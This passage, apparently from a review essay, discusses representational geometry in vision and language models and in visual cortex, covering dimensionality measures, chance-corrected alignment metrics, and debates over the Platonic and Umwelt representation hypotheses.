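Shared dimensions may also explain why the best model of visual cortex is so hard to find. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared 224 models, varying architecture, objective or training images while keeping other factors as similar as possible. Mahner and colleagues cite this study as part of the evidence that training data and objective often affect a model's match with brains and behaviour more than architecture does.

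Many of the models predicted brain responses about equally well, even though their representations clearly differed. Conwell and colleagues suggest that the standard methods of linking models to brains may be too flexible. This fits the earlier finding that linear prediction separated families of vision networks less well than RSA or CKA did. Architecture may therefore matter even when it changes encoding scores only slightly, because those scores reflect only what a linear map can extract.

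### High linear dimension and low local dimension

Two studies reached opposite results about the dimension of networks' representations because they measured different kinds of dimension. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found that networks with higher latent dimensionality were better at predicting visual cortex. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, found the opposite for local intrinsic dimension.

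Elmoznino and Bonner estimated linear dimension. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along a layer's principal components, their measure is

ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Effective dimension (ED) measures how evenly a layer's activity spreads across different directions. Three directions with equal variance give an ED of 3, while variances of 10, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.04 because almost all the activity lies along one direction. Across 568 layers, mostly from ResNets, those with higher ED tended to better predict activity at 168 recording sites in monkey IT. The relationship also held among networks compared at the same layer, where they have the same number of units. It was weaker in most lower visual areas and absent in monkey V1.

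Yu and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension in a small neighbourhood around each image. The idea is to count how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. If points are spread evenly along a curve, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a surface it multiplies the number by four, and in a solid by eight. If Tⱼ is the distance from an image's representation to its *j*th nearest neighbour, the estimate from *K* neighbours is

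m = (K − 1) / [log(T_K/T₁) + log(T_K/T₂) + … + log(T_K/T_{K−1})],

averaged over all images. In ConvNeXts, a family of convolutional networks, a lower *m* went with better prediction of human visual cortex, higher accuracy on ImageNet and greater similarity to the most accurate network. These relationships were strongest for small neighbourhoods and weakened as *K* grew.

A representation can have a high linear dimension but a low local dimension, as the twisted loop of head-direction activity does. Representations of images in categories can also have this property, for example when two networks each sort images into 50 compact, well-separated groups.

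| | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrangement of the group centres | All equally far apart | Spread evenly over 5 directions |
| Variation within each group | Along 2 directions | Along 8 directions |
| Effective linear dimension | About 49 | About 5 |
| Local intrinsic dimension | About 2 | About 8 |

Network A scores well by both standards. It separates many groups of images, and similar images within a group vary in only a few ways. The differences between groups determine its linear dimension, and a neighbourhood within one group includes only the variation there.

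The prediction methods also differed. Yu and colleagues reduced every network to its first 300 principal components before fitting the brain data, which limits how much a network can gain from extra linear dimensions. Elmoznino and Bonner fitted the data without this step.

The word "local" should be read with some caution because it covers very different neighbourhood sizes. When Yu and colleagues extended their analysis to 51 networks with four types of architecture, they used the sizes that had worked best in the earlier analysis, which were 50 images for similarity between networks and 1,000 for similarity to the brain. The relationships remained significant across architectures, though weaker, and choosing the sizes this way may have made them look somewhat stronger than they are.

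### Why these correlations do not show cause

Neither study changed a network's dimension while holding everything else fixed. Yu and colleagues found that larger models, and models trained on more data, had lower local dimension and matched the brain more closely. Size and data could therefore improve the match in some other way, with lower local dimension as a side effect. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism is unclear.

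A lower local dimension cannot always be better. A network that arranged all pictures of dogs along a single curve would have a local dimension of one for those pictures, but it would lose most of the differences among dogs, which a brain needs to keep.

High linear dimension could improve prediction almost by chance. Elmoznino and Bonner illustrate this with a simulation in which the brain and the model each represent a sample of all the features that natural images contain. A model with more dimensions is more likely to include the brain's features, even if the brain has only a few. They point out that their results are therefore weak evidence about the dimension of visual cortex itself. The relationship also appeared with RSA, which involves no fitting, so a more flexible regression cannot be the whole explanation.

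An earlier version of Conwell and colleagues' study compared trained networks with very different architectures and found no relationship between their effective dimension (ED) and how well they predicted brain responses. Elmoznino and Bonner respond that normalisation and other design choices can change a network's variances without changing what it has learned, so ED means something different in each architecture. This is a good reason to compare similar networks, but also to doubt that ED itself produces the match with brains, since a designer could raise it without making the network more brain-like. Lampinen and colleagues raise a related concern about comparisons with brains, because networks can represent some features much more strongly than others for reasons unrelated to the features' importance.

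In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 594 vision models with fMRI recordings. They found a correlation of 0.53 between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its similarity to the brain, measured by CKA, so accuracy accounted for about 28% of the variation in similarity. They also tracked models through training and found that similarity to the brain improved before performance did. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards good performance, but the order of these changes doesn't establish that one caused the other. A network might, for example, learn general image features first and the particular labels of a test later.

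A better experiment would train networks with the same design, images and amount of training, but add a penalty that raises or lowers one kind of dimension. If similarity to the brain changed while accuracy stayed about the same, that would be much stronger evidence that dimension matters. The penalty could have other effects, so the researchers would need to try several ways of changing that kind of dimension.

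### How geometry changes across visual areas

Representational geometry varies between the brain's visual areas. In *Why All Roads Don't Lead to Rome*, Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues (2025) used fMRI data from eight people to measure how quickly variance falls from one principal component to the next. They compared responses to repeated showings of the same images to avoid counting random noise as signal.

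In most areas of the ventral stream, the variance of the *n*th component was roughly proportional to 1/n, so the tenth component had about a tenth of the variance of the first. Most of the activity in such a code reflects broad distinctions, such as indoors or outdoors, but some reflects fine ones. With 1,000 components, its ED would be about 34. Elmoznino and Bonner's best-performing networks came close to this 1/n pattern.

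Some higher areas, including parts of the temporal lobe, did not fit this pattern. Effective rank, another measure of dimension, rose along the hierarchy, with a correlation of 0.69 between an area's effective rank and its position. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that higher areas concentrate on a limited but fairly large set of features that matter for particular tasks.

This interpretation was tested in a ResNet-18. After the network learned from images without labels, its variances followed the same kind of pattern as those of most brain areas. With further training to name objects, the pattern broke down as accuracy improved. The architecture had not changed, so the new objective must have changed the geometry.

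Specialisation is therefore a plausible explanation for the poor fit in higher brain areas, but weak fMRI signals could also be responsible. Signals are weak in parts of the temporal lobe, which leaves fewer components that researchers can measure reliably. Recordings from individual neurons in these areas would be a useful check. If specialisation is the right explanation, researchers should not expect one set of geometric properties to describe the whole visual system, or a single network layer to match all of it.

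### The same geometry in different layouts

People also differ in how activity is laid out across the cortex. One person's brain might respond to faces in one patch and to houses in the next, while another person's has the two patches swapped. Even so, the responses to a face and a house can differ by the same amount in both brains.

*Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (Petre, Lindquist and Wager, 2026) compared brain maps and representational geometries in fMRI data from 414 people. In higher-order cortex, the geometries were similar across people even though the maps varied a lot. Differences in maps accompanied differences in geometry only in regions under strong architectural constraints, such as the highly myelinated areas that handle sensation and movement.

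Artificial networks that start from different random weights can likewise form similar geometries with different layouts, if their architecture allows it. More rigid wiring may leave fewer layouts that produce the same geometry. The human evidence for this is correlational, and myelin is only an indirect sign of how constrained a region is.

Petre and colleagues also studied 394 twins and found that geometries were less heritable than maps and were sensitive to the environment the twins developed in. Genes may therefore have more influence on where the cortex represents something than on how it relates that thing to others. This fits the DINOv3 results, in which training on the right images made models more brain-like, although the twin study cannot identify which experiences mattered.

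## Whether large models converge, and on what

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. On this view, models trained only on pictures and models trained only on text are becoming more alike, even though we might expect them to differ if experience shapes a brain's representational geometry. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. The hypothesis compares pictures and sentences to the shadows, and the reality that models are supposed to be recovering to the objects.

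### The evidence offered in 2024

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models, grouped by how many tasks in a standard benchmark each performed well on. The strongest models had representations more similar to each other than the weakest models did.

Huh and colleagues compared vision models given 1,024 Wikipedia images with language models given the captions. They measured alignment by how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared. Better language models aligned more closely with vision models and also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. But the highest overlap was only 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether this was strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

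Besides the multitask, capacity and simplicity hypotheses, they gave a mathematical argument about what models converge on. Suppose the world is a series of separate events, and each kind of data gives every event its own symbol. Some networks learn by distinguishing symbols that occur close together from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best representation for this task makes the inner product of two symbols *a* and *b* equal, up to a constant, to

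log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict.

For example, suppose poodles appear 5% of the time, parks 10%, and both together 2%. The formula gives log 4, or 1.39, whether the symbols are pictures or words, so a vision model and a language model would have the same value. Now suppose that beagles are as common as poodles but appear together with parks only 0.5% of the time, and that both breeds are called "dog" in captions. The vision model's values are 1.39 for poodles and 0 for beagles, while the language model has a single value of 0.92 for "dog".

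The argument therefore requires that no kind of data loses information. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that real data do lose information, since no picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". In a preliminary test, more detailed captions made language and vision models more alike, as the argument predicts.

### What chance alone would produce

An alignment score means little unless we know what unrelated representations would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that for CKA this chance score depends on the size of the models. Two layers of *d* units that respond at random to *n* inputs score about d/(d + n) on linear CKA, as do two sets of random feature directions. With 1,024 inputs, the chance score is about 0.5 for layers of 1,024 units and 0.8 for layers of 4,096 units.

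| Units per layer | Linear CKA | Overlap of ten nearest neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Activity in real networks is concentrated in fewer directions, which lowers the chance score for CKA. But a wider model can still score higher without being more similar to the model it is compared with. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level does not depend on width.

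Deeper models also have an advantage because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Models with 24 and 40 layers give 960 pairs, and the best of 960 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 100.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each image had a random partner. They used the same shuffle for every layer, took the highest score again, and repeated the process many times. If τ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, a raw score *s* becomes

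(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if *s* is below τ. A perfect match still scores 1.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction reduced the correlation between alignment and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points remain after one is rotated to fit the other. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

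The trend in neighbour overlap survived correction partly because little of the overlap was due to chance, which also means that width cannot have caused the trend. But the models did not agree on how far away the neighbours were. A version of CKA sensitive only to nearby points showed no alignment after correction. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. They do not know why models would agree on neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

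### How local the agreement is

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1% of the collection, which is not very local. A car's nearest neighbours might be any other vehicles, because the collection contains nothing closer. With millions of images, a vision model can find other cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car.

Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between image and text models on an item's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Agreement stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1%, and pairs of models that used the same kind of data kept their agreement as the collection grew. The researchers concluded that images and text share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them. Neither richer captions nor stronger language models closed the gap, and the improvement from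 stronger language models levelled off among recent ones.

*From Plato to Aristotle* replied in October 2026 that the fall in overlap results at least partly from testing at a finer scale. In its own tests, the collection grew from 256 images to 16,384. At the typical rates of decline, a vision model and a language model would keep about 9% of their original overlap, two vision models about 42%, and two copies of a language model trained from different random seeds about 96%.

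The scale did change, but that does not justify the stronger claim. Models that shared fine structure would still agree at a finer scale, as the two copies of the same language model nearly did.

### How taking the best layer can hide a trend

The October 2026 reply gave a stronger objection to the finding that the CKA trend disappears. The chance level of CKA rises with a layer's effective dimension. When researchers take a maximum over layers, the layers with the highest chance level tend to determine the threshold τ, and these may not be the layers that match best.

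Suppose a small model's best match is 0.30 and the highest chance level in any of its layers is 0.10. Its corrected score is 0.20/0.90, or 0.22. A larger model has a better match, 0.40, at a layer whose chance level is also 0.10, but another of its layers has a chance level of 0.30. Its corrected score is therefore 0.10/0.70, or 0.14, which is lower than the small model's because of a layer that did not produce the match. If we had corrected only the matching layer, the larger model would have scored 0.33.

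*From Plato to Aristotle* measured how CKA with vision models changed with size in four families of language models. The table gives rank correlations between size and the highest CKA score across layers.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia was the only family whose raw score grew faster than the chance level, and the only one that clearly kept its trend after the correction. When the researchers instead compared fixed layers, either the middle or the last, the correction did not change the direction of the trend in any family.

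This leaves global convergence an open question. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. The results also depended on how the activity vectors were processed. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme activity values before scaling each vector to length 1. When the October researchers scaled the vectors without limiting extreme values, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. If such a small change can reverse even the neighbour trend, a trend within one family is weak evidence either way.

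### Shared links with different lengths

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The trend could therefore have disappeared because the measure was global or because it used distances.

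Separating the two required a global measure that ignores distances. The measure used was the number of links that two models' minimum spanning trees had in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. This overlap rose with model ability much as neighbour overlap did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

They then gave a shared link less weight if its length differed between the models. A setting τ, unrelated to the threshold τ above, controlled how strict this was. The last two columns show how much of the original score remained.

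| Setting τ | Weight of a link 10% longer in one model | Neighbours | Spanning tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores must fall as the test gets stricter, so the decline proves little. The better evidence is that the rise in scores with model ability also flattened at both scales. You et al. concluded that models converge on which inputs are related but much less on the distances between them.

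The evidence for convergence at the global scale is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and *From Plato to Aristotle* found that about 88% of the links two models shared were of this kind. Comparing the trees therefore mostly repeats the local test. The number of other shared links was usually above chance, but there was no clear evidence that it increased with model size.

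A curve relating one model's distances to another's explained almost nothing beyond what a straight line did. The mismatch was therefore not a consistent distortion either, such as one model stretching large distances more than the other, because a curve would have removed most of it.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as the same representation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that any claim about a representation should state which transformations leave it unchanged. By that standard, the Platonic hypothesis has been tested in a weaker form than its mathematics implies. Huh and colleagues' idealised networks would have the same distance between every pair of inputs, but most of the evidence only compares which inputs are nearest to each other.

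### Untrained language models

*Convergence Without Understanding* compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems, using the activity at the last position of each prompt. The average CKA between pairs of models was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for versions of the same models with random weights. The paper concludes that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer design, and that training drives models apart.

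The first conclusion is reasonable. Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so a high CKA score cannot by itself show that models have learned the same thing. Similar inputs can produce similar activity even without training, as in Chen and Bonner's untrained vision networks.

Chance agreement may account for part of both scores, since the study used plain CKA with only 800 inputs. Two unrelated layers of 2,000 independent units each would score about 0.71. The real chance levels could differ between trained and untrained models, and the study did not shuffle the problems to measure them. It also measured overlap of the five nearest neighbours, for which chance is under 0.01. Untrained models scored higher on this measure too, at 0.592 against 0.435 for trained models, so a flaw in CKA cannot fully explain the result.

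The claim that training makes models less similar is much less certain because it depends on which layers are compared. In the same study, trained models scored 0.944 in their middle layers, above the untrained average. They scored 0.875 in the layers before information about the correct answer became readable, and 0.274 in the layers after that. An average over all layers therefore mixes high scores with low ones. The paper does not report which layers were used to calculate the 0.612 or how the random weights were drawn.

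The embedding layer's CKA was 0.000, which the paper attributes to the models' different vocabularies. But even unrelated representations of 800 inputs normally score above zero. The score would also be zero if every prompt ended in the same token, because the embedding at that position would not vary.

A fairer test would compare trained and untrained models layer by layer, with a chance level for each. It would also need to check what makes the untrained models' representations similar. The problems came from four collections that differ in subject and format, so networks could look similar just because they all separate the collections.

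### Attributes that models may share

An input could have the same neighbours in different models, but at different distances, if the models detect the same attributes but weight them differently. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) describes a representation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input, plus some noise. An input has the same attributes whichever model processes it, but the directions, weights and noise can differ between models.

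Suppose a lemon is yellow, sour and a fruit; a lime is green, sour and a fruit; and a canary is yellow, a bird and a singer. Suppose also that the attributes' directions are at right angles and that every attribute except colour has a weight of 1.

| Weight of colour | Lemon and lime, inner product | Lemon and canary, inner product | Lemon's nearest neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | Lime |
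| 1.2 | 2 | 1.44 | Lime |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2.25 | Canary |

The first two models agree on the lemon's nearest neighbour but disagree considerably on how much closer the lime is than the canary. The third gives colour enough weight to make the canary the nearest neighbour instead. In a large collection, many inputs share nearly the same number of attributes, so small differences in weights would reorder neighbours more often. This could explain why models agree only coarsely.

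Bangachev and colleagues tested their account with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each representation as a combination of a few features. The sparse versions of image and text representations were often more alike than the originals. Subtracting each model's average representation and scaling the vectors to length 1 consistently increased alignment. Models represented common words more similarly than rare ones, and the mismatch was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling noise would be.

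This is good evidence that attributes are part of what models share, but it doesn't show where the attributes come from. They could reflect the structure of the world or the distinctions people make when they write text and choose pictures. The result for common words also suggests that the amount of shared training data matters.

### Three explanations for convergence

The simplest explanation for convergence is that pictures and text describe the same world, so a model that gets better at predicting either one should recover more of the same structure. This would explain why models that share no inputs still have some nearest neighbours in common. But people choose what to photograph and what to write about, so pictures and text are not independent views of the world.

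The contravariance principle attributes convergence to a shared task. Vision and language models usually have different training objectives, but both may need to separate animals from vehicles, which could be enough to produce coarsely similar representations.

Shared design and data may account for much of the similarity among language models. Most are transformers, and many learned from overlapping collections of web pages. Results from untrained models show that design can contribute to similarity even before learning starts. Shared design and data are a weaker explanation for the agreement between vision and language models, although both often use transformers and data that people selected.

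### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of these explanations. *Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the part of the world that matters to a particular organism. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to us, but does not see red. The paper extends the idea to artificial networks, whose architecture, training data and objectives limit what they represent.

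The Umwelt view predicts that two systems will be alike only where their constraints overlap, so systems should form clusters instead of approaching a single best representation. A system that differs from the others has not yet converged on the Platonic view, but on the Umwelt view it may be just as well adapted, but to different needs.

Their evidence is that differences between systems follow a pattern:

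- **Species.** Mantis shrimp have sixteen types of photoreceptor and humans have three. Bogong moths have neurons tuned to the stars for navigation. Patterns of brain connectivity also reflect how closely species are related.
- **Individuals.** People disagreed about the colours of the same photographed dress. Learning to read, or years of playing Pokémon, can give people brain regions that respond specifically to what they learned.
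- **Models.** Standard vision networks tend to recognise objects by texture, while people rely more on shape. Better performance does not always make a network more brain-like.

Bosch and colleagues argue that studies have found so much convergence because they sampled a narrow range of systems. People took the photographs, named the categories and designed the networks. Agreement among these models could show that they belong to one human-centred cluster, not that every capable system would belong to it.

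This criticism of the evidence is fair, but the examples from species are weaker evidence against the Platonic hypothesis than they seem. Huh and colleagues accept that systems with different information cannot form identical representations, and they suggest that the information shared between two kinds of data limits how well models can align. A bee and a person receive different light, so both hypotheses predict that their representations will differ. The dress is better evidence against the Platonic hypothesis because everyone saw the same picture.

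The Umwelt hypothesis also risks explaining any result, because researchers can attribute similarities between two systems to shared constraints and differences to a constraint they don't share. It becomes testable only if researchers measure how much the constraints overlap before they measure how well the representations align. Networks that differ only in their random seed are awkward for the hypothesis, since they share their architecture, data and objective but can still represent inputs differently, and those differences look more like noise than adaptation.

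### Separating data, task and architecture

The explanations make different predictions when systems share some of these factors but not others.

| Explanation | Same data, different tasks | Same task, different architectures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared world | Alike if both tasks require broad knowledge of the world | Alike once both systems are capable enough |
| Shared task | Alike only in what both tasks require | Alike if the task is demanding enough |
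| Shared design and data | Still largely alike | Less alike, even at equal performance |
| Umwelt | Partly alike, with differences that follow the tasks | Partly alike, with differences that follow the architectures |

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the first case directly. They made images that each contained a digit and a shape and varied in colour, then trained pairs of networks on the same images while varying how much the two networks' tasks overlapped. In one pair, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In other pairs, each network learned two attributes, and the two networks shared one of them. In the last pair, both networks learned all three attributes. The more the tasks overlapped, the more similar the representations were.

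In separate experiments, Li and colleagues kept the task the same and varied how many training examples two models shared. Image classifiers, image generators and small language models all generally formed more similar representations when they shared more examples, too. Sharing both data and tasks had the strongest effect, so neither alone is enough to explain similarity.

In the experiment with labels, the tasks became harder as they became more similar. The networks that learned only shapes or digits had 8 or 10 classes to distinguish, while those that learned all three attributes had 800. According to the contravariance principle, harder tasks alone could make the networks more alike. Adding more attributes to the images would let researchers give two networks equally hard tasks with different amounts of overlap.

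Li and colleagues did not compare architectures. Wu and colleagues compared vision networks and found that architecture mattered less among those trained without labels than among those trained on human labels. The effect of architecture therefore seems to depend on the training objective, which fits the Umwelt hypothesis better than an explanation based on architecture alone.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a shared world, because the networks in each comparison learned from similar images or text. Bosch and colleagues suggest studying less familiar senses, such as smell and echolocation. A network that learned about objects only from echoes would have very little data in common with a vision model, even though both learned about the same world. If their representations grew more similar as the networks improved, and were more similar than those of untrained networks or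 shuffled pairs, that would be much better evidence for the Platonic hypothesis than another comparison of photographs and captions.
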